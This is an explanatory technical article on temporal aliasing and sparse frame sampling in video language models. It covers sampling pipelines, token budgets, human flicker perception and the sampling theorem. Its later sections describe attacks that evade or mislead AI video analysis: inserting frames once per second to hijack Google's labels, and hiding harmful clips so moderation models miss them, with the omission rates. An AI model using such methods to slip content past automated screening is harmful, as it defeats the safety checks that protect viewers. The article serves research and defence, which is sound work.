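# Temporal aliasing and sparse-frame attacks on video understanding models

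## How people and video models take in a video

Temporal aliasing and sparse-frame attacks can lead a person and a computer model to understand the same video differently. A video is a sequence of still pictures, or frames, usually 24 to 60 per second. A person watching the video receives all of them, and human vision blends the fastest changes into a steady impression. A video language model, which is a language model that answers questions about a video, usually receives only a small selection of the frames. People use these models to summarise lectures and news broadcasts, search surveillance footage and screen uploads for harmful material, and they often rely on the model's text instead of watching the video.

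A viewer may plainly see something that appears only in frames the model never receives. The model may also base its entire answer on sixteen frames, one of which was shown for a thirtieth of a second and barely registered with the viewer.

### From the file to the answer

Software first decodes the compressed file into frames, each a grid of pixels. A two-minute clip at 30 frames per second yields 3,600 frames. A sampler then keeps a few and discards the rest. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, describe what typically happens next. A visual encoder, a neural network trained on a large collection of images and captions, turns each kept frame into a grid of vectors called visual tokens, each of which stands roughly for one region of the picture. A compression step then reduces the number of tokens. Averaging neighbouring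 tokens, for instance, can shrink a 14 × 14 grid to 7 × 7, or from 196 tokens to 49. Some designs compress much further, such as LLaMA-VID, an open model that keeps only two tokens per frame. Another small network, the projector, maps the remaining tokens into the space of vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model then generates its answer from one long sequence that contains the visual tokens of all the kept frames and the tokens of the user's question.

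Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, put the same pipeline into two lines of notation, here slightly simplified:

S = π(V, q)

y = h(g(V_S), q)

V is the video and q is the question. The sampler π picks S, a set of K frame positions, and V_S is the frames at those positions. The function g covers the encoder, the projector and the compression, h is the language model, and y is the answer. The full video appears only in the first line. If two videos have the same frames at the positions in S, and the sampler picks S for both, the model receives the same visual input and cannot distinguish them, however different they look to a person watching.

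Evidence can also be lost after sampling. Compression may blur it away, or the language model may give it too little weight. Zhu and colleagues call the loss at the sampler "omission" and the later loss "suppression".

Most of the systems that Cao and colleagues review reuse encoders built for single images. The language model then has to infer motion and flicker only from differences between one frame's tokens and the next frame's.

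### Why most frames never reach the model

A language model accepts a limited number of tokens at once, and the video frames share that space with the text. Cao and colleagues write the constraint as N·P + L ≤ B, where N is the number of frames, P the number of tokens per frame, L the length of the text and B the model's limit. Their example uses a limit of 8,192 tokens, which GPT-4 had. At 196 tokens per frame, 41 frames nearly fill that space. Compressing each frame to 49 tokens makes room for about 165 frames, still a small part of the 3,600 in a two-minute clip.

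Token limits have since grown more than a hundredfold, but they are still too small to hold every frame of a long video. In Google's *Video understanding*, the developer guide for its Gemini models (as of 25 October 2026), a frame takes 66 tokens at low resolution and 258 otherwise. At 30 frames per second and 258 tokens per frame, each second of video would take 7,740 tokens. A model with room for a million tokens would be full after little more than two minutes, or a little over eight at low resolution. At one frame per second, a million tokens hold about one hour of video at high resolution or three hours at low resolution, including sound. Google gives these same limits for its million-token models.

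Measurements in *Gemini 3 Flash*, a cost comparison by the GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage, are consistent with these figures. A 30-minute evening broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high resolution, or about 106 and 311 per second. The project put the price of a whole day of one channel at $4.55 at low resolution and $13.45 at high. Sending all 30 frames of every second would multiply the picture part of that cost by thirty.

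### How samplers choose

Uniform sampling takes frames at equal intervals, regardless of their content, and typically includes the first and last frame. It is simple and takes almost no compute, and many open models use it. However, it is no more likely to select an informative moment than a dull one, which matters most in long videos with few important events.

Similarity-based sampling starts from a denser set of frames and removes near-duplicates. One method, Semantic-aware Key-frame Extraction, computes a vector for each frame with a network such as CLIP, which relates images to text, then compares the vectors in pairs and removes frames that closely resemble another. The remaining frames are more varied than a uniform selection, but the method doesn't use the user's question, so it keeps frames that look unusual even if they are irrelevant.

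Prompt-guided sampling scores candidate frames by their relevance to the question and prioritizes those that score highest. The scorer may be a lightweight image-and-text model or, as in the method FRAG, a full video language model, which requires more computation. Adaptive Keyframe Sampling (AKS) also rewards coverage of the video, so that the chosen frames do not all cluster around one moment. Zhu and colleagues judge that these methods generally suit the task better than the alternatives. They also note that the methods may miss context that matters to the meaning of the video but only weakly matches the wording of the question.

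Similarity-based and prompt-guided samplers choose frames by comparing or scoring a set of candidates. If those candidates come from a sparse pass over the video, the samplers cannot select a frame that the pass skipped.

In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of sampler matters for brief events, using 1,000 questions whose answers depend on short moments. They timed 609 event intervals in a subset, and 87.7% of these lasted a second or less. They gave each of three open models 64 frames per video, chosen either uniformly or by adaptations of two relevance-based samplers, AKS and A.I.R. Qwen3.6-27B answered 21.4% of the questions correctly with uniform sampling, 21.2% with AKS and 20.5% with A.I.R. Gemma-4-31B improved slightly, from 24.0% with uniform sampling to 24.9% with AKS and 25.0% with A.I.R. The AKS version covered fewer of the timed events than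 uniform sampling did, 567 against 582. With these relevance scorers and this number of frames, choosing frames by their content had almost no benefit over choosing them uniformly.

### Frame rates and frame budgets

A fixed frame rate and a fixed frame budget behave very differently on long videos. At a fixed rate of one frame per second, the sampling gap (the time between two neighbouring sampled frames) stays at one second, and the number of frames grows with the video. A frame budget is the same number of frames for every video, so the gap grows instead. Cao and colleagues found that budgets of 8, 16 or 32 frames were typical of the models they reviewed in 2025. Sixteen frames from a two-minute clip leave gaps of eight seconds.

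Some set-ups combine the two rules and sample at a fixed rate until they reach a cap. Simple division gives the gaps for evenly spaced frames that include the first and the last:

| Sampling rule | 1-minute video | 10-minute video | 1-hour video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame per second, no cap | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| 1 frame per second, at most 64 frames | 1 s | 9.5 s | 57 s |
| Budget of 32 frames | 1.9 s | 19 s | 1 min 56 s |
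| Budget of 16 frames | 4 s | 40 s | 4 min |

Gemini samples video at a fixed rate. In October 2026 the default for all Gemini models was one frame per second, and Google warned developers that fast action might lose detail at that rate. Developers can change the rate, but Google Cloud's programming reference gives a maximum of 24 frames per second, so even the highest setting drops frames from an ordinary 30 frames-per-second file. Google's *Media resolution*, as of 30 October 2026, lists 70 tokens per frame by default and 280 at high resolution, while its video guide lists 66 and 258. This difference is too small to affect the calculation above.

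Since September 2026 Google has also offered a mode that fits neither rule. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a loop in which the model loads frames, sound or a transcript on demand and can revisit a stretch of video at a higher frame rate. It reports up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy than with fixed-rate processing. By late October the mode worked with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest flagship, and with several smaller models, but developers had to switch it on. It should help most when a question points to a particular moment. The benefit is harder to predict for a brief event that leaves no trace in the transcript or in a coarse first pass, because there is little to trigger loading more frames around it.

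How OpenAI's models take in a video depends on how it is submitted. As of 20 October 2026, OpenAI's developer guide to image inputs covers only still images, allows up to 1,500 per request, and sets no frame rate. A developer who sends a clip to GPT-6 Astra as images therefore extracts the frames and decides how many to send. OpenAI's *Processing and narrating a video with GPT-4.1-mini's visual capabilities* demonstrates this procedure with an older model. At one frame per second, 1,500 images cover 25 minutes. By OpenAI's formula for Astra, a frame of 1,280 × 720 pixels uses 173 tokens at the low detail setting and 1,104 at the high one, so 1,500 frames use about 260,000 tokens at low detail or about 1.7 million at high. A request may well reach the model's token limit before it reaches the image limit.

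The ChatGPT app accepts video files. According to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, it may use tools to analyse them and may not analyse the entire video. OpenAI gives no sampling rate or frame budget there, so users cannot work out the sampling gap.

Anyone running a model with openly available weights can set its sampler, so a published figure often describes one particular set-up. In their main tests of 2026, Liu and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma 4 at one frame per second, with a cap of 64 frames for models that took sequences of frames. They raised the cap to 128 when they raised the rate to 5, 8 or 16 frames per second. Such a cap can make the nominal rate misleading, because 128 frames cover only eight seconds at 16 frames per second, and longer videos are sampled at a lower rate. These are the testers' settings and should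 not be taken as Alibaba's defaults. For Gemma 4, CloudInsight's *Gemma 4 Multimodal Applications* gives a maximum of 60 seconds at one frame per second, but this figure is provisional because it comes from an undated third-party blog post.

### How people see rapid change

The human eye receives light continuously rather than selecting frames, and the visual system smooths the signal over time. If a lamp switches on and off slowly, a person sees it flicker. As the switching speeds up, the flicker becomes fainter, and above a rate called the flicker fusion threshold, the lamp looks steady at its average brightness.

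The fastest flicker people can see depends on its contrast, so there is no single limit. A strong alternation between light and dark remains visible at rates where a faint one does not. *Perceptual Visibility Model for Temporal Contrast Changes in Periphery* (Tursun and Didyk, 2022) cites measurements that De Lange published in 1952, made with a small patch of light about two degrees across. His observers were most sensitive to flicker at around 10 Hz (cycles per second), meaning they could detect it there at the lowest contrast. Their sensitivity fell steeply at higher rates and reached zero near 60 Hz.

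The threshold also rises with the logarithms of brightness and area, until it levels off. It rises with distance from the centre of gaze, which is why people sometimes notice a flickering screen only from the corner of an eye, but falls again beyond 30 to 60 degrees. Fine detail makes flicker harder to see. Tursun and Didyk showed four participants, including themselves, small patterns that alternated with their own negatives at 20, 30 or 60 Hz, at 10 to 40 degrees from the centre of gaze. Coarse patterns at the slower rates needed the least contrast for the flicker to be seen, while fine patterns at high rates needed close to the highest contrast the display could show. The experiment had few participants and did not cover central vision.

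When two colours of equal brightness alternate, people stop seeing the change at around 15 to 25 Hz by textbook accounts, depending on the conditions, which is a much lower rate than for changes in brightness. An old laboratory method for matching the brightness of coloured lights depends on this difference. The experimenter alternates two lights fast enough for their hues to merge, and the observer adjusts one of them until the remaining flicker, which comes from the difference in brightness, is as weak as possible. Tursun and Didyk leave pure colour changes out of their model, so their figures apply only to brightness.

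As it smooths over time, the visual system also adds up light, an effect called temporal summation. Under Bloch's law, the visibility of a faint flash shorter than roughly a tenth of a second depends on its total amount of light, so a flash of half the strength and twice the duration is about equally visible. In bright surroundings this period shrinks to a few hundredths of a second. A tenth of a second spans three frames of video at 30 frames per second and six at 60, so under dim conditions light from several neighbouring frames can add up.

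Visible persistence, popularly called persistence of vision, is the brief continuation of a visual impression after its stimulus has gone. The psychologist Max Coltheart reviewed the evidence in *Iconic Memory and Visible Persistence* (1980) and distinguished two effects that earlier writers had conflated. People continue to see a brief display for a fraction of a second after it ends, and they also retain information about it that lets them report details. Visible persistence lasts longer after a short stimulus than after a long one, and longer after a dim stimulus than after a bright one. It is therefore a poor model of a camera with its shutter left open, because the camera adds up light in the same way whatever the picture contains.

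Films appear to move because the brain detects changes of position between one picture and the next. Popular accounts often credit persistence of vision instead, but lingering images alone would pile up into a smear. The brain processes that detect movement can fail on their own. In 1983 the neuropsychologist Josef Zihl and his colleagues described a woman with brain damage who could recognise objects and colours but had lost most of her perception of movement, so that tea pouring into a cup looked frozen. Seeing motion is also separate from seeing steady light. Twenty-four pictures per second are enough for convincing motion, but 24 flashes per second would flicker badly, so film projectors flash each picture two or three times.

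### What an ordinary video file can carry

A video alternates fastest when its odd frames show one picture and its even frames show another, so one full cycle takes two frames. The highest frequency it can carry is therefore half its frame rate, which is called the Nyquist limit. This is 15 Hz for a file at 30 frames per second and 30 Hz for a file at 60. The screen also limits the frequency. A monitor that refreshes 60 times per second cannot show alternation above 30 Hz, whatever the file contains.

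People are close to their most sensitive to flicker when light and dark alternate at 15 Hz. They see strong flicker at this rate and miss only very faint changes. At 30 Hz they are less sensitive, so a weak, dim or finely detailed alternation may fuse into steady light, but a large, high-contrast one on a bright screen still flickers. Strong light and dark fuse completely only at about 60 Hz, which requires a video at 120 frames per second and a screen that can display it. Tursun and Didyk used a 120 Hz display for this kind of stimulus.

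Colours of equal brightness fuse more easily. At 15 Hz, whether they fuse depends on the brightness, the size of the area and how different the colours are. At 30 Hz most people see a single mixed colour, such as yellow from red and green. The two brightnesses have to match closely for the particular screen and viewer, because any remaining difference shows up as brightness flicker. An ordinary video file can therefore show people a colour that appears in none of its frames, and a sampler that takes single frames from it passes on only the red or the green.

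## What temporal aliasing is and what it is confused with

Temporal aliasing makes a change that is too fast for the sampling rate look slow or static. For example, if a video alternates between red and green frames and a sampler takes only the red ones, the result looks like a still picture. Another example is the wagon-wheel effect in film, where the spokes of a fast wheel seem to turn slowly backwards or stand still because each frame shows them close to where other spokes were in the frame before.

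### The sampling theorem and the alias rule

Sampling theory treats the brightness of each point in the picture as a signal that varies over time. This signal is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. By the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine the signal completely, including its values between the samples, if all of these frequencies are below half the sampling rate. This limit, called the Nyquist limit, is 15 Hz for a video file at 30 frames per second but only 0.5 Hz for a model that receives one frame per second.

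Exactly at the limit, the result depends on when sampling starts. Samples taken once a second from a 0.5 Hz wave may fall on every crest and trough, or they may fall only on the midpoints and show no change.

For a wave of frequency f sampled s times per second, the apparent frequency is

f_apparent = the smallest value of |f − ks| over whole numbers k

Sample number n comes at time n/s, when the wave has completed fn/s cycles. A wave of frequency f − ks has completed exactly kn fewer. Because kn is a whole number, the two waves are at the same point in their cycles at every sample. Their samples are therefore identical, so it is impossible to tell from the samples which wave produced them. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) derive the same result for video features in *Low Pass Filter for Anti-aliasing in Temporal Action Localization*. If only every Nth value is kept, the resulting spectrum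 is a sum of N shifted copies of the original. Where the copies overlap, fast changes add to the slow ones and distort them.

Suppose a clock hand turns clockwise 0.9 times per second and a sampler takes one frame per second. With k = 1, the rule gives an apparent frequency of |0.9 − 1| = 0.1 Hz. Successive frames show the hand at 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of a turn, so it appears to move anticlockwise by a tenth of a turn each second. After ten seconds, the hand appears to have made one anticlockwise turn, although it has actually made nine clockwise turns.

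A flashing lamp gives a similar result. If it flashes at 0.9 Hz, stays lit for a fifth of each cycle and is sampled at one frame per second, only two neighbouring frames in every ten show it lit. The lamp appears to give one long flash every ten seconds, when it actually gives nine short ones. Each frame shows the lamp accurately, and only the apparent speed of the flashing is wrong.

### Two alternating pictures

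The extreme case is a video at 30 frames per second that switches between two pictures, A and B, on every frame, so the cycle repeats at 15 Hz. Numbered from zero, the even frames show A and the odd frames show B. A sampler that takes every thirtieth frame picks frames 0, 30, 60 and so on, which are all even, and the model receives only A. If the sampler starts one frame later, it picks only odd frames, and the model receives only B. In both cases, the alias rule gives an apparent frequency of |15 − 15 × 1| = 0 Hz, which is a still picture.

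If the stride (the number of frames from one sample to the next) is odd, the model instead receives both pictures. Sampling every twenty-ninth frame, for example, gives A, B, A, B, and the pictures seem to swap about once a second. The apparent frequency is about 0.52 Hz, half the new sampling rate.

Samplers with a fixed frame budget often have a stride that is not a whole number, so rounding affects which frames they select. Sixteen evenly spaced frames from a two-minute clip, including the first and the last, are 239.93 frames apart. If the sampler rounds each position to the nearest frame, the first eight samples show A and the last eight show B, as if the video had changed once, halfway through. If it rounds down, the first sample shows A and the other fifteen show B.

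The pattern has a simple algebraic form. Frame number n is

frame n = (A + B)/2 + (−1)ⁿ (A − B)/2

The first term is the average of the two pictures, and the second is the alternation around it. When a sampler takes only even frames, (−1)ⁿ is always 1, so the second term is constant and the sum is always A. No later processing of the sampled frames can recover the other picture.

### Averaging before frames are dropped

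Temporal anti-aliasing applies a low-pass filter before sampling to keep slow changes and weaken fast ones. An ideal filter would leave frequencies below the Nyquist limit unchanged and remove those above it.

The simplest practical filter replaces each moment with the average over a window of W seconds. A wave of frequency f keeps this share of its strength:

|sin(πfW) / (πfW)|

A slow wave barely changes within the window, so averaging hardly affects it. A wave that completes a whole number of cycles within the window spends as much time above its mean as below it, so averaging cancels it completely. The table gives the results for a one-second window and one frame per second.

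| True frequency | Apparent frequency after sampling | Strength left by the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 0.1 Hz | 98% |
| 0.5 Hz | 0.5 Hz | 64% |
| 0.9 Hz | 0.1 Hz | 11% |
| 1.4 Hz | 0.4 Hz | 22% |
| 15 Hz | 0 Hz | 0% |

Averaging reduces the false 0.1 Hz wave from the first example to about a ninth of its strength. The filter is far from ideal, because it also weakens a legitimate change at 0.5 Hz by over a third and lets through more at 1.4 Hz than at 0.9 Hz.

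The formula assumes continuous light, so its results are slightly off for a video file, which stores separate frames. In the alternating video, averaging any even number of consecutive frames gives exactly (A + B)/2. Averaging an odd number leaves some of the alternation, a third of its original strength for three frames and about a thirtieth for twenty-nine. Either way, the sampler now passes on something close to an equal blend of A and B, wherever it starts.

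Fast changes can also carry useful information, and a filter discards it. Jin and colleagues therefore had their network, which locates actions in long recordings, learn a separate cutoff for each stretch of video. On average, vigorous actions such as dunking a basketball received noticeably higher cutoffs than throwing a discus. The higher cutoffs let through some aliasing but preserved more detail, which improved the network's results on dunks. But they filtered features inside a network, so their result does not show how averaging the picture itself would affect a video language model.

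### Other failures that look similar

A model can miss something in a video for reasons unrelated to aliasing, and a wrong answer alone rarely reveals which reason applies.

Omission occurs when the sampler selects no frame that shows the content. Suppose a phone number is on screen for two seconds of a ten-minute video, and the model receives sixteen frames about 40 seconds apart. The chance that any of them shows the number is about 5%. Omission can be checked by comparing the times of the sampled frames with the times when the content is visible. Sampling at random times helps distinguish omission from aliasing. In the alternating video, about half of the randomly timed frames would show B, but the phone number would still be missed about 95% of the time because it is on screen so briefly.

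The mathematical boundary between aliasing and omission is less clear, because a brief flash is a sum of many waves, some of them very fast. A slow sampler therefore violates the sampling theorem for a single flash too, and an engineer could reasonably call any resulting error aliasing. The narrower meaning is more useful here because aliasing produces a false pattern in the sampled frames, while omission leaves no trace of the event. Averaging also affects the two differently. Averaged over a 40-second window, the phone number would appear at only 5% of its original contrast.

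Suppression, by contrast, is a loss of information inside the model. For example, a model may fail to report a small picture in the corner of every frame, even though any choice of frames would include it. Zhu and colleagues define suppression by its effect on the visual tokens, which are almost the same as they would be without the content. To test for it, one can confirm that the sampled frames contain the picture, then weaken or remove the compression step and ask the model again. Zhu and colleagues removed compression and confirmed that it had discarded the evidence in the cases they tested.

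Integration failure occurs when a model receives content spread over several frames but does not combine it. For example, a sign might show the letters of a four-letter word one at a time, each for a second. At one frame per second, the model receives all four letters but may still fail to report the word. Asking about each frame separately tests whether the model can read the letters, and putting the four letters side by side in one still image tests whether it can read the word. If it succeeds at both and fails only on the video, it has not combined the frames.

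A flicker perturbation is a deliberate set of small frame-to-frame changes in brightness or colour, chosen to make a model mislabel a video. A person watching a perturbed video of a cat still sees the cat, and perhaps a faint shimmer. Giving the model every frame distinguishes the perturbation from aliasing. The sampler cannot create a false slow pattern if it drops no frames, but the perturbation can still work. Comparing it with random flicker of the same strength shows whether its particular design matters or whether any flicker would confuse the model.

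These failures can occur together. In the alternating video, a sampler that returns only A also omits B. This is aliasing because B fills half the video, and the sampler misses it only because the stride matches the alternation.

Published work often uses "aliasing" more broadly. *EchoPrune* (2026), a method for reducing the number of visual tokens, treats 192 frames as the complete video and attributes the moments missed at 32 frames to aliasing. By the definitions above, those are omissions. The frame-replacement attack that Cao and colleagues published in 2025 also relies on omission, since it places harmful content in frames that a sparse sampler is unlikely to select. Zhu and colleagues classify it the same way. *PAS* (2025) applies a Nyquist condition to the waves in a model's position code, which marks where each frame belongs in the sequence. A video can meet that condition and still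 contain movements that are too fast for the sampler.

### Whether errors begin at the Nyquist limit

Current video language models make errors well below the Nyquist limit. Above it, they often don't receive the frames they would need to answer correctly. The clearest evidence comes from *The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which varied the number of events and their rate separately.

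Baskar and colleagues generated 24-second animations of three kinds: a ball touching the walls of a box, an object blinking, and a diagram moving from one state to another. Each clip contained between 0 and 12 events, at one of eight rates from 0.5 to 4 Hz. They made ten versions of each combination, with different colours, shapes and starting times, for a total of 2,190 videos. The models had to count the events. A model was considered reliable up to a given count if it answered at least eight of the ten versions correctly at that count and at every smaller one.

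Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received about one frame per second, gave the correct count for 37.1% of the state-change videos, 19.6% of the bouncing balls and 6.4% of the blinks. It reliably counted up to 12 state changes at 0.5 and 1 Hz, but only two at 1.5 Hz and usually only one at higher rates.

This drop occurs at about the rate of change expected from the sampling. At one change per second, each state lasts a second and should appear in one sampled frame. At 1.5 changes per second, some states fall between frames. A full cycle requires a change and a change back, so one change per second is an alternation of at most 0.5 Hz, which is the Nyquist limit for this input.

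Blinking is harder because each blink is a full cycle, so even the slowest rate, 0.5 Hz, is at the limit. At exactly one frame per second, the alias rule reduces the eight tested rates to two apparent ones, with blinks at 1, 2, 3 and 4 Hz appearing at 0 Hz and blinks at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 Hz appearing at 0.5 Hz. Gemini could not reliably count even a single blink, but that may be omission, because a single blink can fall between two frames.

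The main Gemini results therefore do not isolate a weakness in reasoning. Baskar and colleagues group rates up to 2 Hz as "low frequency", but 2 Hz is four times the limit for sampling at one frame per second. With five or more events at 2.5 Hz or faster, Gemini gave the correct count only 0.2% of the time and listed 18.1% of the events that occurred. Sparse sampling alone could account for much of this poor performance.

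Other experiments in the same work tested models below the limit. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba, received two frames per second, which puts the limit at 1 Hz. Events at 0.5 Hz then have four frames each, but Qwen was unreliable at that rate on all three tasks, even with a single event.

Baskar and colleagues also gave Gemini more frames of the bouncing ball. Sampling at four frames per second raised its accuracy from 19.6% to 29.3%. At ten frames per second, the limit is 5 Hz, above every rate they tested, and Gemini reliably counted one wall contact at all rates up to 4 Hz. The extra frames helped it find an event, but it still did not keep count reliably and had no stable region of success with many contacts.

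The event times Gemini reported became less accurate with denser sampling. Their agreement with the real events, scored to penalize both missed and invented events, fell from 36.6% with the original video input to 3.7% at four frames per second. This fall is weak evidence about what Gemini could detect, because switching from a video file to a series of images may itself have disrupted how it tracks time. In 28.3% of trials, its final count was correct although its list of events was poor, which shows that a correct count can be a lucky guess.

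In a further test, Baskar and colleagues removed the need to search for wall contacts by supplying three frames for each one, taken at the moment of contact and a tenth of a second before and after it. Gemini's accuracy rose to 68.6%. It was nearly perfect with up to five contacts, then fell to 66% with six, 57% with eight and almost zero with ten or more. Gemini failed on long sequences even though counting the groups of frames would have been nearly enough to get the answer. Neither aliasing nor omission can explain that result, which fits an integration failure much better.

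How much of a model's error comes from missing frames depends on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol counted blinks correctly in 7.1% of videos at one frame per second and 14.4% at two, but in 76.4% when it received frames selected from around each blink. Missing frames clearly caused most of its errors on blinks. On state changes, it scored only 8.5% with selected frames, compared with 55.5% to 58.8% with two frames per second throughout. Baskar and colleagues suggest that a model needs the frames between changes to follow the state. That may be true of GPT-5.6 Sol and of Gemini, which also did much worse with the selected frames, but the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B improved with them from 26.6% to 69.4% on the same task.

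They also report that at one frame per second, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a good list of events but a wrong count in 29.7% of trials. This figure probably overstates the model's trouble adding up the events it lists, because a list can miss one of six events and still qualify as good, and a count that matches that list is then wrong.

Studies of natural video are less informative about the limit, because nobody controls the speed of the events filmed. *Understanding Aliasing of Human Activity to Optimize Spatiotemporal Resolution and Computational Efficiency*, an undated report that accompanies MI3 Lab's *InfoRates* benchmark, is the largest such study considered here. It tests TimeSformer (which takes 8 frames), VideoMAE (16) and ViViT (32), all action recognisers, which are networks that assign a clip to one of a fixed list of actions. The tests use two collections of clips, UCF-101 and Kinetics-400,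 and combine five levels of coverage, from 10% to 100% of a clip's frames, with five strides, from every frame to every sixteenth.

Reducing coverage from 100% to 25% lowered accuracy in every case:

| Collection | Network | Mean accuracy at 100% coverage | Mean accuracy at 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | TimeSformer | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| UCF-101 | VideoMAE | 79.9% | 62.7% |
| UCF-101 | ViViT | 83.6% | 70.4% |
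| Kinetics-400 | TimeSformer | 74.0% | 63.4% |
| Kinetics-400 | VideoMAE | 75.7% | 68.5% |
| Kinetics-400 | ViViT | 76.0% | 67.8% |

This loss, which the report labels an "aliasing drop" and presents as confirmation of the sampling theorem, is closer to omission than to aliasing. Coverage measures how much of the clip a network can use, and a network that receives frames from only a quarter of a dive may never receive the part that identifies it. Varying the stride is closer to a test of aliasing, and its effect was uneven. At full coverage on Kinetics-400, accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a percentage point between strides. On UCF-101, VideoMAE scored 86.9% at a stride of one but averaged 79.9% across all five strides. Coverage and stride both had statistically significant effects overall, but the report calculates the two effect sizes from differently pooled data, so the sizes do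 not show which matters more.

The report also leaves measuring motion frequencies to future work, so its results cannot locate the Nyquist limit for any action. Its examples show that lost accuracy is not a reliable sign of fast motion. Reducing coverage sharply lowered accuracy on yo-yo tricks and jumping jacks, which are fast, but also on waiting in line. Accuracy on typing held up well even though fingers move quickly on a keyboard, probably because a single frame showing a keyboard is enough to recognise the action.

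Older and smaller experiments have the same difficulty. *ConvNet Architecture Search for Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (2017) reports 46.1% accuracy on UCF-101 with every fourth frame and 38.8% with every eighth. The number of frames stayed the same, so the longer stride also made each clip cover more time. *Effect of Temporal Resolution on Zero-Shot Semantic Understanding of Rapid Human Actions* (2026) used kendo strikes filmed at 120 frames per second and reduced to as few as 10. Accuracy was highest at the full rate, at 83.3%, but there were only 12 recordings, three for each of three types of strike and three with no strike. A strike doesn't repeat, so a sampler is more likely to miss its decisive moment than to alias it.

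For ordinary movement, more frames may help only a little. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) found that doubling the rate from two to four frames per second raised a model's accuracy by 0.99 percentage points on MotionBench, a test of fine-grained motion understanding. A version of the model with extra training on actions scored 3.31 points higher than the original when both used four frames per second.

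## Content that falls between the sampled frames

An uploader who knows or guesses which frames a system samples can hide material in the skipped frames, or put material in the sampled frames so that it dominates the system's interpretation of the video. Researchers first demonstrated the second attack in 2017, on a commercial service.

### Google's video labeller in 2017

Google had just launched Cloud Video Intelligence, a service that returned labels for the objects in a video and for each of its shots (the stretches between cuts). In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) inserted a still picture of a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop into three sample videos from Google's demonstration site, once every two seconds. At 25 frames per second, the picture filled one frame in fifty.

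In all twelve combinations, the top label described the inserted picture, with a confidence of 89% to 99%. The service originally labelled one of the videos "wildlife" and "zoo", among other things, but the video's top label became "Audi" when the car was inserted. Changing the labels of each shot required inserting one picture per second.

*Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) describes tests from April 2017 that investigated why this worked. The group submitted the same video several times and got identical labels and confidence scores, which suggested that the service always used the same frames. They then made a one-minute video showing a single picture of a building and replaced one frame in each second with the car. Every label described cars when the car was the first frame of each second, and buildings when it was in any other position.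 The pattern held for videos with different lengths, frame rates and compression formats, so they inferred that the labeller used only the first frame of every second.

The service reported 60 shots in the one-minute video no matter where in each second the car appeared, so its shot detector must have detected the inserted frames even when the labeller skipped them.

This attack uses aliasing in the strict sense. If a picture recurs once a second and the sampler takes one frame per second at the right moment, the picture appears in every sampled frame, because its alias frequency is |1 − 1| = 0 Hz. With one insertion every two seconds, the picture filled half of the sampled frames and still displaced all the original labels. At lower rates, some videos received labels for both the inserted picture and the original content.

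Hosseini and colleagues proposed random sampling as a remedy. A picture in one of every 25 frames would then make up about 4% of the sample on average. They could not change Google's sampler, so they simulated random sampling by putting the picture in two random frames per second. The service returned mostly the original labels and none for the picture.

They described the insertions as hardly noticeable but did not test this on viewers. They argued that people need about 50 milliseconds to take in a picture, while a frame at 25 frames per second lasts only 40. Even if viewers could not recognise the picture in that time, they might still notice a flash once a second, which is far too slow to fuse into steady light. A fainter version, blended into the original frame, also changed the labels and would be harder to see.

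None of the later studies discussed below retested the service, so the 2017 results are not evidence of how it samples video now.

### Hiding four seconds of footage

In 2025, Cao and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which a person can see harmful material that the model fails to report. The peer-reviewed version appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026.

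The attacker does not know the model's design, weights, training data or sampling rate, and cannot test a video on the model beforehand. The attacker knows only that such models generally sample few frames, compress them heavily and give visual evidence little weight. The harmful material must remain visible to people, which rules out single-frame flashes and imperceptible pixel changes.

They inserted the material in three ways:

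- **Frame replacement** overwrites four seconds of the video, at a random point, with a full-screen harmful clip.
- **Corner inset** plays the clip in the bottom-right corner of every frame, at a fifth of the frame's width and height, or 4% of its area.
- **Transparent overlay** blends the clip into every frame at 50% opacity and repeats it if it is shorter than the video.

The inset and overlay are useful comparisons for frame replacement because they rule out omission.

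The tests used 200 ordinary videos from LLaVA-Video-178K, a dataset common in research on video language models, and ten clips each of violence, crime and pornography. Cao and colleagues paired each ordinary video with a random clip from the category being tested. They asked five open models a direct question, such as "Does this video contain violence?" The omission rate is the share of these videos for which the model answered no. Despite its name, it includes every no, whatever the cause.

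| Model | Frame replacement | Corner inset | Transparent overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 100 / 85 / 100 | 100 / 95 / 74 | 92 / 68 / 87 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 97 / 74 / 41 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 100 / 78 / 100 | 98 / 73 / 65 | 90 / 61 / 78 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 98 / 94 / 100 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 95 / 84 / 99 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 95 / 98 / 100 | 96 / 97 / 100 | 90 / 95 / 100 |

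*Omission rates in per cent, for violence / crime / pornography.*

The omission rate for frame replacement, averaged over the three categories, ranged from 93% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B to 100% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. Each category contains only ten harmful clips, so differences between categories are less certain than one might expect from 200 videos.

### The chance of missing a clip

How often should a sampler miss a four-second clip? Suppose a clip of length d starts at a random time and neighbouring sampled frames are g seconds apart. If the clip starts within the last d seconds before a sampled frame, it is still running when that frame comes. If it starts earlier in the gap, it ends too soon. For a clip shorter than the gap, the chance of a complete miss is therefore

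P(miss) = 1 − d/g

A clip at least as long as the gap between sampled frames always contains a sampled frame. Whether it is shorter or longer than the gap, a clip of duration d contains d/g sampled frames on average, where g is the length of the gap.

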